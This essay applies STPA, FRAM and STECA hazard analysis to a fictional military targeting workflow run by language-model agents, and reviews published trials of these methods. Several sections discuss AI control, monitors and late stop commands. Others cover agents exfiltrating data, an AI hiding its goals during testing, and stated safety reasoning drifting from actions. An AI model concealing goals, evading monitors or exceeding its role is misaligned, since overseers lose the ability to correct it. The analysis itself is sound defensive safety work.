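The approval rate depends on how many packages are faulty and how many of those the reviewer catches, so worse drafts and weaker checking can cancel out. Even if the drafts stayed as good as before, weaker checking would be hard to see in the rate. Six of the 240 packages would be faulty, and a reviewer who caught only half of them would approve 98.75% of the packages. A difference of three packages is well within ordinary daily variation.

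Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. In a separate experiment, 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary requests, and only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published these results to support replacing such requests with an automatic check. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an officer reviewing targets. Users of the agent rejected 39% of its plans, however, which suggests that people examine a few large decisions more closely than many small ones.

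In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with a coding agent, with planted faults that the supplied tests did not detect. The participants fixed 28 of 71. In 65 of the 71 cases they did at least one check beyond the required test, but many of these checks, such as rerunning the supplied example, were too general to expose the fault. They were almost as confident when they missed a fault as when they fixed one, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 failures. Reviewers could therefore miss faults even when a log shows that they opened the source report, or when they say in a survey that they felt careful.

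Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Repairing the fault may account for part of the difference, and programming tasks are a poor guide to how long an intelligence package needs. Still, even when participants missed the fault, they spent on average almost three times the two minutes available on a busy day.

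It isn't certain that hurried reviewers rely more on the machine. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, notes that some experiments found more reliance on automation under time pressure and others found less. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the size of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. The headquarters should therefore measure how much its own reviewers rely on the machine under time pressure, though even a sceptical reviewer can't read 40 source reports in two minutes.

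Keeping 12 minutes per package would take six reviewers. The alternative is to choose which packages get the time. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), people asked to oversee an AI that graded tests first regraded everything themselves, then proposed concentrating on a subset, such as tests with extreme scores. If the reviewer gave 12 minutes to each of the 30 packages nearest to protected sites, the other 210 would get 34 seconds each. That may be acceptable if the commander knows about it. If the reviewer doesn't tell the commander, the commander will go on believing that somebody has checked every package. Handing the surplus to other agents also has a drawback, because people would then see the work through those agents' filters. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) points out that people at AI companies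 already see agents' work mostly this way.

### Planted errors and second reviews

Planted errors directly measure how often a reviewer catches faults, which the approval rate cannot do. The safety officer adds two packages with known faults to each shift, which gives 40 results after 20 shifts. A reviewer who catches 90% of such faults over the long run would catch fewer than 32 of the 40, the table's threshold, only about 2% of the time. A reviewer who catches 70% would fall below it about 89% of the time. The two packages take four minutes to review on a busy day.

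The result applies only to the kinds of fault somebody planted. In the programming study, the share of faults that participants fixed ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. The planted packages should therefore cover the main loss scenarios, such as the word "possible" being dropped or a clearance for the wrong place, in the same mix each month. Otherwise the score could rise because the faults had become easier to catch. Planting faults also creates a hazard, since a false package could reach the commander. Software has to block every planted package, whatever the reviewer decides.

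Planted cases can improve performance as well as measure it. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, studied people looking for cancerous cells in images. People miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In a field experiment, 20% of the ordinary images showed cancerous cells, and participants also received test images with feedback. They missed fewer cancerous cells in the ordinary images when half the test images contained them than when 20% did. The headquarters can't make half its live packages faulty, but the reviewer could start each shift with ten practice packages, five of them faulty. Nobody seems to have tested this, and it might also lead the reviewer to return more good packages.

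Seeing one failure is unlikely to keep people alert for long. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second result comes from only six people, so it is no more than a hint.

A second review finds real faults, including kinds that nobody thought to plant. Suppose another officer rechecks a month's 240 packages without seeing the first reviewer's decisions. The first reviewer returned six packages and the second would return eight, including three of the same ones. If the two work independently, the estimated number of faulty packages is 6 × 8 / 3 = 16. Together they found 11, so about five got past both. The true number is probably higher, because two officers with the same training tend to overlook the same things.

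How the headquarters combines the two officers' opinions also matters. In an earlier experiment that Epping and colleagues reanalysed, 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, and people missed 51.1% of these on average. A majority vote of seven people did slightly worse than one person, because voting helps only when each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. Faulty packages may be even rarer than the cancerous images were, so the headquarters should stop a package if either officer objects.

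### Changes that require a new analysis

Leveson uses the word "signpost" for a change that designers can foresee and plan a response to, such as a new model. Assumption checks are for changes nobody planned. Either can show that part of the analysis is out of date, and how much the analysts have to redo depends on what changed:

| Change | What to redo |
|---|---|
| A new purpose, region or type of target | Everything, starting with the losses and hazards |
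| A new agent, tool, communication path or approver | The control structure, then the later steps for everything connected to the change |
| A new exception, permission or routing rule | The unsafe control actions it affects, including their order, and their loss scenarios |
| More packages than the limit for more than a few days | The reviewer's unsafe control actions and loss scenarios |
| A new model or prompt | The loss scenarios for that agent, and the tests of the whole workflow |

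A new clinic on the protected-site list requires none of this, because the workflow exists to handle such entries. Replacing a model usually doesn't change the losses, hazards or control structure. The exception is when staff respond to a more capable model by giving it new work that makes it a controller, such as letting the identification agent pick the targets for the options.

Small changes can add up even if none reaches a threshold, so the headquarters also needs fixed dates, perhaps twice a year, for the analysts to compare the running workflow with the one they first examined. They should do the same after any serious incident. The indicators may have failed to prevent it because nobody chose the right one, because its owner stopped checking it, or because the staff did not act on the warning. A new indicator would help only in the first case.

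## What happened when the methods were tried on AI agents

The headquarters workflow is fictional, and so are most of the systems on which researchers have tried STPA and related methods since language models became common. Nobody seems to have published an STPA of a military workflow run by several language-model agents. *Engineering Governable Agentic Workflows with Large Language Models for Defence Decision Support* (Rousek, 2026) offers a conceptual framework for such workflows that emphasizes workflow engineering and auditability. The nearest military case is the Norwegian drone course, where Stensrud and colleagues studied people directing drones. Armed forces may have done analyses that they have not released, but the published evidence comes from simpler systems.

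### Question-answering systems for military staff

An early trial came from the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University that the federal government funds. *Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems* (Schulker, 2024) examined a proposed system that would answer staff officers' questions about planning orders, which can each exceed 100 pages. One part of the system finds relevant passages, and a language model writes the answer. The loss to prevent was a planning decision based on faulty information.

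Schulker listed 17 unsafe control actions and compared them with the measurements then available for language models. Some kinds of measurement were irrelevant to the losses, and the research literature contained nothing useful for measuring cyber and information security risks. The technology has changed since, but this kind of comparison is still a sensible use of STPA, because a headquarters can easily collect test scores that are unrelated to the harm it fears.

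The list itself is weaker. One entry, "LLM provides non-factual response", gives no context. A wrong answer about a unit's fuel matters much more when a convoy is about to leave than when someone is writing a history of the operation. Without that context, the entry describes one component going wrong, which an analyst using FMEA would probably have written too.

*Hazard Analysis for RAG-LLM Systems* (Charnetzki and Pomales, 2025) applies STPA to a language model that looks up documents before it answers. Charnetzki and Pomales work for MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, in support of the Pentagon's office for developmental testing. Their slides, which the Systems Engineering Research Center hosts, use a fictional example of intelligence analysis presented as business intelligence.

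According to the slides, starting the analysis from a blank page was very hard and slow, even for experts, and long lists of hazards overwhelmed the people who had to decide what to test. The slides therefore condense hazards from the literature into six scenarios, such as a user who cannot correct a poor answer. In the example ratings, only poor output that nobody detects scored high on both technical risk and mission impact. The slides propose testing for it at several levels, from benchmarks of the model alone to trials of whether users notice bad answers, but report no test results.

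*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), one of their sources, studies real incidents. It borrows from STPA's first two steps and acknowledges that it is less structured than a proper application. Using it helps tie the six scenarios to harm that has occurred, but all six concern people using a single system. Nothing in them would prompt analysts who started there to look for a case where one agent gives a clearance for the yard and another applies it to the warehouse.

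### Single agents, and one tool with several controllers

Mylius's *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) deals with an agent that runs research experiments inside an AI company. The agent can read and write code, and the company doesn't know whether it is trustworthy. In a talk, *STPA & AI Control*, Mylius describes the main loss as the unauthorised loss of intellectual property, and the hazard as the agent sending sensitive data to outsiders. A company could use the causes the analysis identifies to check its safety case, the structured argument that its safeguards are good enough.

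Barrett and colleagues report that this analysis found causes that unstructured methods may miss. Showing that unstructured methods do miss these causes would require a second team that examined the same system without STPA and did not find them.

Barrett and colleagues' December 2025 study provides a table of prompts for STPA's fourth step. The table sorts ways of losing control of an AI system by where they occur in the control loop. For example, managers may know they should switch a system off but depend on it too heavily to do so. They may also relax a safeguard after a period when only luck prevented incidents, or deploy a system that isn't capable enough for its task.

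They tried the table on their fictional intelligence agency and found it straightforward to use, with many of the rows applying. This was an easy test, because they had invented the agency themselves. They also did not compare the table with any other framework. The table covers only a human controller overseeing a process that contains AI, during operation, and they left systems with several agents for later work. The headquarters could still use the prompts to study how the commander oversees the workflow.

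Bellay, Balint and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents*, start from the fact that engineers already build safe systems around fallible people. They take twelve familiar causes of human error and look for a counterpart to each in agents. The counterpart to fatigue is having to work with more context than the agent can process, and the counterpart to complacency is relying on training data when newer information is available. Their remedies include changes to the agent's surroundings, such as giving data-heavy subtasks to specialised agents or having "critic" agents check plans for danger.

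This position paper reports no experiment. Its comparisons are useful starting points, but problems with similar causes may need different fixes. For example, the remedy for a tired human reviewer is a break, but for an overloaded AI summariser it is fewer reports at a time.

Only one of the systems in these trials clearly exists, the hazard-analysis tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*. The controllers in its STPA are an on-call engineer, an export gate, a language model, programs that validate the model's output and a program that handles voting. The analysis found hazards such as the tool emailing a report while validation errors are unresolved, or the model's governing rules changing between runs. It found them with the four ordinary types of unsafe control action, although *Who Analyses the Analyser?* claims that classical STPA never raises such hazards. The novelty is therefore mostly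 in the choice of system. The analysis is still useful evidence that a control structure can include a language model alongside other programs and a person.

### Gaps in what AI companies publish

The most detailed trial is the June 2026 study by Carlucci and colleagues, who applied three methods to a coding agent inside a generic AI company, which they reconstructed from published safety frameworks, risk reports, legislation and research. They did not estimate probabilities, partly because no catastrophic loss of control has ever occurred, so there is no data from which to calculate a rate. They assumed that the company already had access controls, monitoring, restricted environments for agents and human code review, and asked what risks remained.

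The first method, STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis), is for systems that exist only as a concept. Analysts take a document describing who will be in charge of what and check that every control loop is complete, that someone holds each safety responsibility, and that the controllers coordinate. AI companies don't publish such a document, so Carlucci and colleagues compiled one from their sources. In it they found 21 control relationships and about 50 gaps or questions about consistency.

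Four of the 21 had no named controller:

- maintaining the policy on what the agent may access
- assessing catastrophic risk and summarising it every quarter
- pausing, restricting or rerouting the use of a model
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

Five had no stated feedback. Two of these were a senior safety officer's decisions about how far to scale up a model and whether to use it internally before a full audit. The documents named someone who could widen a model's use in this way but nobody who could narrow it again. They also described programs that enforce rules but did not specify who writes the rules. The headquarters has the same problem with its age limits for reports, which software can enforce only after someone sets them.

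Carlucci and colleagues counted standard industry practices as present even when the documents did not mention them, which kept trivial omissions off the list of gaps. They also point out that a company may have assigned a job without saying so publicly. The gap is more serious for the catastrophic risk assessment and its quarterly summaries, because California law requires them and outsiders should be able to check who is responsible.

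Combining several companies' documents could also hide gaps. If one company names the person who does a job, the row for the generic company looks complete, even though the other companies may have nobody doing it.

Before buying any software, a headquarters could go through its own concept paper instead of relying on public documents, and identify who takes each action and what feedback that person receives. This might take an afternoon, and it would have shown that nobody could halt an approved order.

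### Stop commands that come too late

For the STPA, Carlucci and colleagues examined seven control actions and wrote 22 unsafe versions of them. They highlight one in which the safety team stops an agent after it has already produced harmful output. An analyst looking for broken parts could easily overlook two ways this could happen: the team recognises the problem but the company's decision procedure takes too long, or the warning is delayed or lost on its way to the team.

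To prevent this, noticing a problem, deciding what to do and delivering the stop command must together take less time than the action takes to become irreversible. Suppose a unit fires 15 minutes after receiving an order, and a clinic opens at its target just as the order arrives. News of the clinic takes 10 minutes to reach headquarters. The duty officer needs four minutes to confirm it and three to reach the unit by radio. Even though nobody has been slow, the halt arrives two minutes after the unit fires.

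Published figures make the concern plausible for AI companies. Where a company gives a figure, a person reviews a flagged session about 30 minutes after it ends. Automatic checks also block some actions immediately, so the delay does not apply to every action.

None of the 22 entries is of the fourth type, in which a controller stops too soon or continues for too long. Writing code and running commands both take time, so this type should apply. The analysis includes an agent that keeps writing code after someone cancels the task, but lists it as a command given too late. It has no entry for an agent that stops halfway through a change. An analysis of the headquarters with the same gap would miss a site-status agent that checks half the list and then reports that it found nothing.

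Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to propose about 250 loss scenarios, which they then verified. The scenarios were too detailed to be useful for such a simple control structure, so another copy of the model grouped them into roughly 30 types. The count of 250 is therefore a poor measure of how thorough the analysis was.

### Sound controls that degrade

The third method is FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method), developed by the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel. Analysts use it to study how ordinary variations in work can combine to cause harm even though every control works as designed. They describe the activities in a system and connect them wherever the output of one affects another. Then they ask what would happen if several activities were barely within their acceptable range at the same time.

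Carlucci and colleagues described six activities, including software development, code review and monitoring, and found four patterns. The headquarters could have a version of each:

| Pattern | At the AI company | Possible equivalent at the headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| Controls drift together | The same policies govern developers, the agent, review and monitoring, and the same pressures loosen them all. | In one busy month, staff widen exceptions, shorten prompts and raise the limit on packages per shift. |
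| A new model arrives | The agent's behaviour changes overnight, but monitoring is still tuned to the old model. | The planted errors test for mistakes that the old summariser made. |
| The agent's work becomes the standard | Code and tests written by the agent become the baseline for judging its later work. | The identification agent treats old packages as evidence about what is on the east bank. |
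| The explanation shapes the review | The reviewer reads the agent's explanation before or alongside the code, and looks for what it describes. | The reviewer reads the drafting agent's reasons before the source reports. |

The first pattern adds to Rasmussen's account of drift, in which one defence can lapse unnoticed because the others still work. Suppose three independent checks each miss 10% of faulty packages, so that one faulty package in 1,000 gets past all three. If the same pressure raises each check's miss rate to 30%, 27 in 1,000 get through. Someone monitoring a single check would see its miss rate triple and greatly underestimate the change in the whole workflow, which now lets through 27 times as many faulty packages.

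Giving the reviewer more time would not be enough to prevent the fourth pattern. Carlucci and colleagues argue that reading the agent's explanation influences even a careful reviewer. The headquarters could show the source reports first and reveal the agent's reasons only after the reviewer has recorded a judgement.

FRAM needed more adjustment than the other two methods. It assumes that technology varies little, which is untrue of language-model agents, so Carlucci and colleagues had to override this. They also discarded two of the six patterns it produced, one because it was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed, and the other because it amounted to ordinary software quality management. Reporting these rejections makes the remaining four somewhat more credible, since it shows that they did not accept every pattern the method produced.

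### How much weight the three-method trial can bear

Carlucci and colleagues did not confirm any of their findings in operation. They relied on public descriptions of how work should happen, although FRAM is meant for observing how it actually happens. They also declined to rank the dangers because they had no data on frequency or severity.

They conclude that none of the findings would have come from testing the model alone. That is probably true of the missing controllers and the late stop commands, which are properties of the organisation. But their introduction already mentions policy drift, automation bias in code review, incomplete monitoring and eroding oversight as possible risks. The analysis describes how these could arise and how they are connected, but it isn't clear that the methods discovered them. No second group examined the same company using other methods.

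A company could settle much of this with its own records. It could measure the time from each alert to the intervention, count its permission exceptions and record how old they are, and sample reviews to track their quality as their number rises. Carlucci and colleagues suggest publishing such figures only in aggregate or redacted form and giving the full data to a designated auditor, because the details could be security-sensitive. A military headquarters would presumably need a similar arrangement, with an auditor who is cleared to see the data and does not report to the section that produces the options.

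### What carries over to agents

The trials support using STPA's basic ideas on agents. Carlucci and colleagues were able to apply STECA and STPA in their standard form. An agent needs a role, commands have contexts, and missing feedback causes much the same problems whether a person or a program needs it. Agents are easier to study in one respect, because software can log every tool call and approval, while two officers may agree on something without leaving a record.

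Timing also matters for AI agents, and probably matters more. Barrett and colleagues expect commands that are mistimed or continue for too long to be especially hard to deal with, because an AI system and the person overseeing it can work at very different speeds.

There is less evidence about several agents working together. The AI company in the three-method trial has one coding agent in its control structure, and the drone operators in Norway were people. The methods are also poorly suited to four features of agent workflows.

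### Process models that nobody can inspect

Analysts cannot look up a language model's process model as they could the Moscow aircraft's, and reading an agent's stated reasoning may not help enough. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) proposes that in long, high-stakes tasks with tools, an agent's statements about safety and its actions gradually diverge. The paper is a diagnostic case study, so it can't establish how often this happens. If it does happen, an analyst who copies the agent's explanation into a loss scenario may be recording the wrong cause. When Reid and colleagues write that an agent "plans", they mean only that its output would count as planning if a person had produced it, and "process model" is best read in the same way.

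Barrett and colleagues reply that people are opaque controllers too, and that STPA has long worked for them. They point out that a chief executive controls an organisation of thousands without knowing what anyone is thinking. This is a good defence of the procedure, since analysts studying pilots work from what the pilots could see and what they did.

This argument defends predictions about behaviour less well. Bellay and colleagues note that small changes in input can produce large changes in a model's output, so it is risky to generalise from a few tests. Barrett and colleagues themselves accept that AI may differ from people in speed and in how far deception could scale.

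The best available answer is to rely less on knowing the process model. Analysts can record what information reached the agent, test the agent in the contexts from STPA's third step, and put the most important limits in separate software. *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (2026) describes such software, which sits between an agent's reasoning and its actions. It checks that actions happen in a permitted order and no more often than allowed. One failure it addresses is an agent using the same approval twice. At the headquarters, the software would stop the orchestrator from using the commander's approval of one option to send out a revised version.

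The harness checks only whether an action may happen at that point, so a permitted action can still have harmful contents. For example, an order containing the warehouse's coordinates would pass if it were sent at the right time. The headquarters therefore still needs its separate check on coordinates, as well as the information-flow rules that Doshi and colleagues propose for what data may go where.

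### Agents that change roles or create other agents

If the orchestrator can add up to three agents to each of the other four roles, the workflow has 256 possible combinations of agents (4 × 4 × 4 × 4), too many for analysts to draw a control structure for each. An agent may also change roles, for example when the orchestrator asks an idle drafting agent to check sites.

Safety researchers had met this problem before language-model agents. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) applies STPA to systems that adapt themselves, and changes of membership and authority are among the patterns that Kopeikin and colleagues identified in teams. The headquarters can build on this by drawing roles instead of individual agents, and by treating "create an agent", "change an agent's role" and "stop an agent" as control actions. The analysts can then write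 ordinary entries for them:

- The orchestrator creates a drafting agent when the block on the clinic has gone only to the existing one (wrong site).
- The orchestrator changes a site-status agent's role before it has finished checking a draft (wrong site).
- The orchestrator does not stop an agent when the commander has cancelled its task (no halt).

These entries lead to rules that hold for all 256 line-ups. A new agent must receive every block in force before it starts work, and it may have only the permissions its role needs. A command to stop a task must reach every agent working on it. Only one agent at a time may have authority to clear a given site.

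This works only if software enforces the list of roles and the paths between them. It also removes some of the flexibility that makes agents attractive, since an orchestrator could no longer invent a new role when a problem seemed to need one. That loss seems acceptable for target options, because a new role would need a new analysis anyway. A team that uses agents to search public documents might reasonably decide to keep the flexibility.

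### Messages that both inform and command

In an aircraft, wheel-speed feedback and brake commands travel as separate signals, but agents often send each other paragraphs, which can mix feedback with commands. Suppose the identification agent writes, "The launcher is now at the warehouse, and the site check is complete." The first half is feedback. The second half may lead the drafting agent to proceed as if it had received a clearance, which the identification agent has no authority to give.

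A thorough fourth step should catch a command that the analysts drew as feedback. That is less reassuring when any sentence can act as a command on any agent that reads it, because the analysts would have to consider a command arrow from almost every agent to every other.

The slides *Use of STPA for analyzing information flows in distributed autonomous systems* (2024) claim more broadly that most accidents and mission failures will come from people or machines misinterpreting information, which leads to errors in transferring control or authority. The slides give this as a reason for modelling such systems. Supporting the claim would require accident data, but the Black Hawk shootdown fits it well.

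The most promising remedy is to separate the two kinds of message. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025), from the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes how an orchestrator may have to turn an agent's free text into a defined action before anything happens. The headquarters could add a check at that step and accept only commands that are on a short list, in a fixed format, and from the controller entitled to give them. The sentence "The site check is complete" would then have no effect, and the drafting agent could use a site only after receiving a clearance record from the site-status agent.

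Bellay and colleagues similarly propose that agents use restricted languages designed for their particular job. This limits what an agent has to interpret and lets something outside the agent verify it.

Free text would still influence which commands an agent gives. A persuasive paragraph about the launcher might lead the orchestrator to release a draft too early, even though the command is correctly formatted. The analysts should therefore keep every free-text channel in the drawing as feedback, and ask in the fourth step what would happen if the text were wrong or an agent read it as an instruction. Restricting the language further would reduce the problem, but patrols see things that a fixed form can't record.

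### Agents and adversaries that work against the constraints

Most of the scenarios so far involve people and programs trying to do their jobs. But an enemy may feed the workflow false information, or an agent may pursue a goal that its developers did not intend. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that FRAM does not cover these cases, because it assumes that people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions.

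STPA is better suited to handling deliberate causes, since its hazards do not depend on anyone's motives. The wrong-site hazard is the same whether a typing error left the clinic off the list or someone removed it. *A Systems Approach for Eliciting Mission-Centric Security Requirements* (2017) uses a modified form of STPA-Sec, the security version of STPA. Analysts start from the outcomes that a mission cannot accept and work back to the control actions and circumstances that could produce them. At the headquarters, analysts could keep the existing losses, hazards and unsafe control actions, and add deliberate causes to the loss scenarios.

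Test results are weaker evidence when faults are deliberate. If a check misses 1% of faulty packages and faults arise by chance, about one in 100 will get through. An adversary does not choose faults at random, so the 1% rate does not predict how many of those will get through. The requirement to pass 300 tentative reports through the workflow therefore provides good evidence about ordinary reports but poor evidence about reports written to deceive.

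For this reason, STPA needs to be combined with adversarial testing, in which one team tries to defeat another team's safeguards. Mylius's analysis assumes that such teams have done this work before deployment, and covers only what happens afterwards. Barrett and colleagues exclude hostile people and outside agents that try to subvert control, but include an AI system that conceals its goals during testing. A headquarters would have to consider all of these threats, and its analysts would need help from people who know how its adversaries operate.

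Barrett and colleagues also consider AI systems so advanced that no control structure could contain them. They suggest that STPA would still be useful, because failing to find a workable structure would show designers that they should not build the system. On a smaller scale, the headquarters can check whether each safety constraint would still hold if a particular agent stopped cooperating. If only the site-status agent's good behaviour keeps the clinic out of the options, the headquarters should add a separate check or give the job to something else.

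## Judging whether a finished analysis is good enough

Before the headquarters workflow enters service, an official must accept its hazard analysis or send it back. That official probably did not help draw the control structure and can't repeat months of work to check it. The decision depends partly on how well STPA has performed compared with other methods and partly on how well this team applied it.

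### The missile defence assessment

In the mid-2000s, the US Missile Defense Agency used a form of STPA on the Ballistic Missile Defense System, which connects radars, ships, command software and interceptors. Many of these had begun as separate projects with their own safety programmes, and the agency wanted to find the hazards created by connecting them. *A System-Theoretic Hazard Analysis Methodology for a Non-advocate Safety Assessment* (Pereira, Lee and Howard, 2006) describes how the team worked. Pereira was the system's safety officer, and Lee and Howard worked for a contractor, Safeware Engineering.

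The team filled in a worksheet for every command. The worksheet's blanks covered roughly the same four types of unsafe control action as current STPA and prompted the analysts to look for missing commands. The team treated each answer as a hypothesis, then searched the requirements, designs and test records for evidence that the designers had dealt with it.

The published examples come from a fictional interceptor system. Its fire control software sends a "fire enable" command that lets the launch station accept launch orders. The software should send this command only if an operator has given permission to fire and the system is tracking an active target. Operators choose the rules for declaring a track inactive, and nobody had considered what would happen if an operator switched off all the rules. Every old track would then stay active, so a mistaken permission could enable a launch when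 there was no target.

In another scenario, the launch station switches from simulators to live interceptors, and a command meant for a test arrives before the fire control software receives notice of the change. Every component works as designed. As with the timed release at the headquarters, the danger comes from a short gap between two messages.

Pereira and colleagues report that the real assessment gave managers a sound basis for accepting risks and planning fixes, but they don't say how many flaws the team found or how long it took. Slides by HyungJun Kim on STPA for subsea equipment cite their paper for the claim that two people found so many flaws in three months that the agency delayed deployment by six months to fix them. Those figures may be right, but they are not in the paper.

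The assessment is also weak as a comparison because earlier analysts had mostly studied the separate parts, while this team studied the connections between them. Any competent analysis of the connections would probably have found something new.

### A blind test on a nuclear plant system

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organisation funded by electricity companies, tested several hazard analysis methods on a case with a known answer. Analysts applied them to a high-pressure coolant injection system, which pumps water into a reactor in an emergency. The slides *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* describe this as a blind study of which methods could identify an accident. Idaho National Laboratory lists the methods compared as FMEA, fault trees, STPA, purpose graph analysis and HAZOP, in which a team works through a design using prompts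 such as "more" and "reverse".

Leveson has said in talks that two graduate students did the STPA in two weeks, and that it was the only method to find the accident. If so, this is much better evidence than the missile defence assessment, because the analysts worked on the same design without knowing what the accident was. But it was only one accident, and a method that lists many scenarios is more likely to include the right one, so an official would want to know how many of the scenarios were useless.

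EPRI found that no single method was enough for digital control systems, and it did not conclude that STPA should replace the others. It later worked with Sandia National Laboratories on a procedure that combines STPA with fault trees.

STPA's developers took part in other favourable comparisons. *Hazard Analysis of Complex Spacecraft Using Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2015) describes work with Japan's space agency, which tried the method on an unmanned spacecraft. According to Kim, STPA found every hazard in the existing fault tree and some additional ones. Leveson (2004) made a similar comparison with MITRE's fault tree for an aircraft collision-warning system in *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*. Analysts have an advantage if they can read an existing fault tree before they start.

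### Experiments with smaller differences

In 2015 Asim Abdulkhaleq and Stefan Wagner had 21 students apply fault trees, FMEA and STPA to train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system. They found no statistically significant difference in how applicable, understandable or easy to use the methods were. STPA produced a wider range of software safety requirements, but took these beginners longer to apply.

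In 2019 Sardar Muhammad Sulaman and colleagues compared FMEA with STPA on a collision avoidance system for vehicles. Both methods found nearly all the same types of hazard. FMEA found more component failures, and STPA found more software errors.

These studies are small, and students may use a method differently from experienced engineers. But the *STPA Primer* points out that few of the older methods have ever been scientifically evaluated, although most are over 50 years old.

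The evidence justifies requiring STPA for a workflow whose main dangers come from software and handoffs, but it doesn't justify dropping FMEA for the servers, radios and network links the workflow runs on.

### Variation, completeness and cost

Different analysts can get different results from the same system because they have to choose the boundary, the controllers and the contexts. Pereira and colleagues reply that fault trees depend even more on experience, since fault tree analysis gives no guidance on which events to include. That is reasonable, but the prompts in a systems-theoretic analysis only ensure that two teams consider the same questions. There seems to be little published evidence on how often their answers agree.

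An official can use this variation to test an analysis. Suppose two teams examine the workflow separately and find 24 and 20 loss scenarios, with 12 in common. The estimate used for the two reviewers' faulty packages gives a total of about 24 × 20 / 12 = 40 scenarios. The teams have found 32, so about eight are missing, and probably more if the teams had the same training. A headquarters that can't provide a second team could still ask an outsider to analyse one command, such as releasing a draft, before reading the first team's analysis of it.

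Nobody can prove that an STPA is complete. Pereira and colleagues stop when they have analysed every control action, which gives the work a definite end. But the headquarters analysts could fill in all 32 entries for their eight commands without noticing that nobody can halt an approved order. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues that the older methods are incomplete too, because they rely on outdated assumptions about what causes accidents. This is a good reason to add STPA.

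An official should also check what a worksheet leaves out on purpose. In the interceptor example, the analysts decide that a missing fire-enable command does not matter, because it can't cause an accidental launch. That is correct for that one hazard, but the missing command could stop the system from intercepting a real missile, so someone needs to confirm that another part of the analysis covers the failure to fire.

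The analysis took two weeks in Leveson's account of the EPRI test and six person-months in Kim's account of missile defence. The systems and the depth of analysis differed, so neither figure is a reliable time estimate for the headquarters. Pereira and colleagues suggest giving priority to the control actions that do most to keep the system out of a hazardous state. For the headquarters, these would probably be clearing a site, releasing a draft, and approving or halting an attack. Starting early also helps, because changing a message format in a sketch takes much less work than changing it in five working agents.

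A paper hosted by the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, suggests that the regulator's staff could use STPA to work out what information they need from an applicant, even when the applicant used a traditional method. On a smaller scale, the official at the headquarters could spend an hour listing the commands that could lead to an attack on the clinic, then look for them in the analysis.

### The missing probability

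STPA does not produce a probability of an accident, which causes a practical problem in the US military because its system-safety standard ranks risk by severity and probability. Under the current edition of that standard, MIL-STD-882E (Department of Defense, *System Safety*, 2012), a hazard that could kill someone is "catastrophic". The risk from such a hazard is "serious" if its probability is "remote" and "medium" if its probability is "improbable". The more serious the risk, the more senior the person who has to accept it.

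An appendix to the standard suggests that "improbable" should mean less than one chance in a million over the life of the system. At 240 packages a day, the workflow would produce 438,000 packages in five years. To show by testing alone that the chance of a fatal error in any of them was below one in a million, testers would need to run over a trillion packages without a failure. The tests would also have to resemble real use, which changes from week to week. A contractor who rates a fatal error in the workflow as "improbable" is therefore almost certainly guessing.

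Because of this difficulty, the standard replaces probability, for software, with the degree of control the software has over the hazard. Software that acts alone needs the most thorough analysis and testing, and software that only informs a person's decision needs less. An STPA gives an official much of the information needed for this classification, because the control structure shows what each agent commands and who can intervene.

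But the lower categories assume that the person or safeguard in between can catch the agent's errors. A contractor might classify the drafting agent as advisory because the reviewer and commander read its work. If the reviewer has only two minutes for each package, the agent has more influence over the attack than that label suggests. Before accepting the classification, the official should ask for results from tests of whether the reviewer catches planted errors.

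STPA can also work alongside probabilities. NEI, the US nuclear industry's trade association, has proposed using probabilistic risk assessment results with STPA to design controls against failures in digital systems. For the headquarters, useful numbers would include how many planted clinics get past both site checks and how long a halt takes to reach a unit. Multiplying such figures into one accident probability would usually require assuming that the checks fail independently, which they probably don't.

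### What the military rules cover

MIL-STD-882E still appears to be the current edition. AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* dates the current text to 27 September 2023, and the Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a local safety supplement issued on 1 May, cites edition E. Slides by DeLuca (2024) report that a working group found 62 gaps in the standard and that an edition F might follow, but there seems to be no public sign that it has.

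EverySpec's *MIL-STD-882 Rev. E* covers hardware and software from design to disposal, so it can apply to decision-support agents. If a contract requires the standard but names no specific task, only the standard's definitions and general requirements are mandatory. A headquarters should therefore name the hazard analyses it wants. For example, the contract could include the standard's optional task on systems of systems, which suits a workflow made from several suppliers' agents. An office that builds its own agents may have no such contract.

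The standard's definition of a mishap has another gap because it covers only *unintentional* death, injury or damage. It probably includes an attack on a clinic that everyone took for a warehouse, but it does not include civilian deaths that a commander expected and accepted. The headquarters analysis counts both, so a contractor who replaced its losses with the standard's definition would narrow the analysis.

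The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 covers autonomy in weapon systems. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The January 2023 text requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. It also requires realistic testing, and senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

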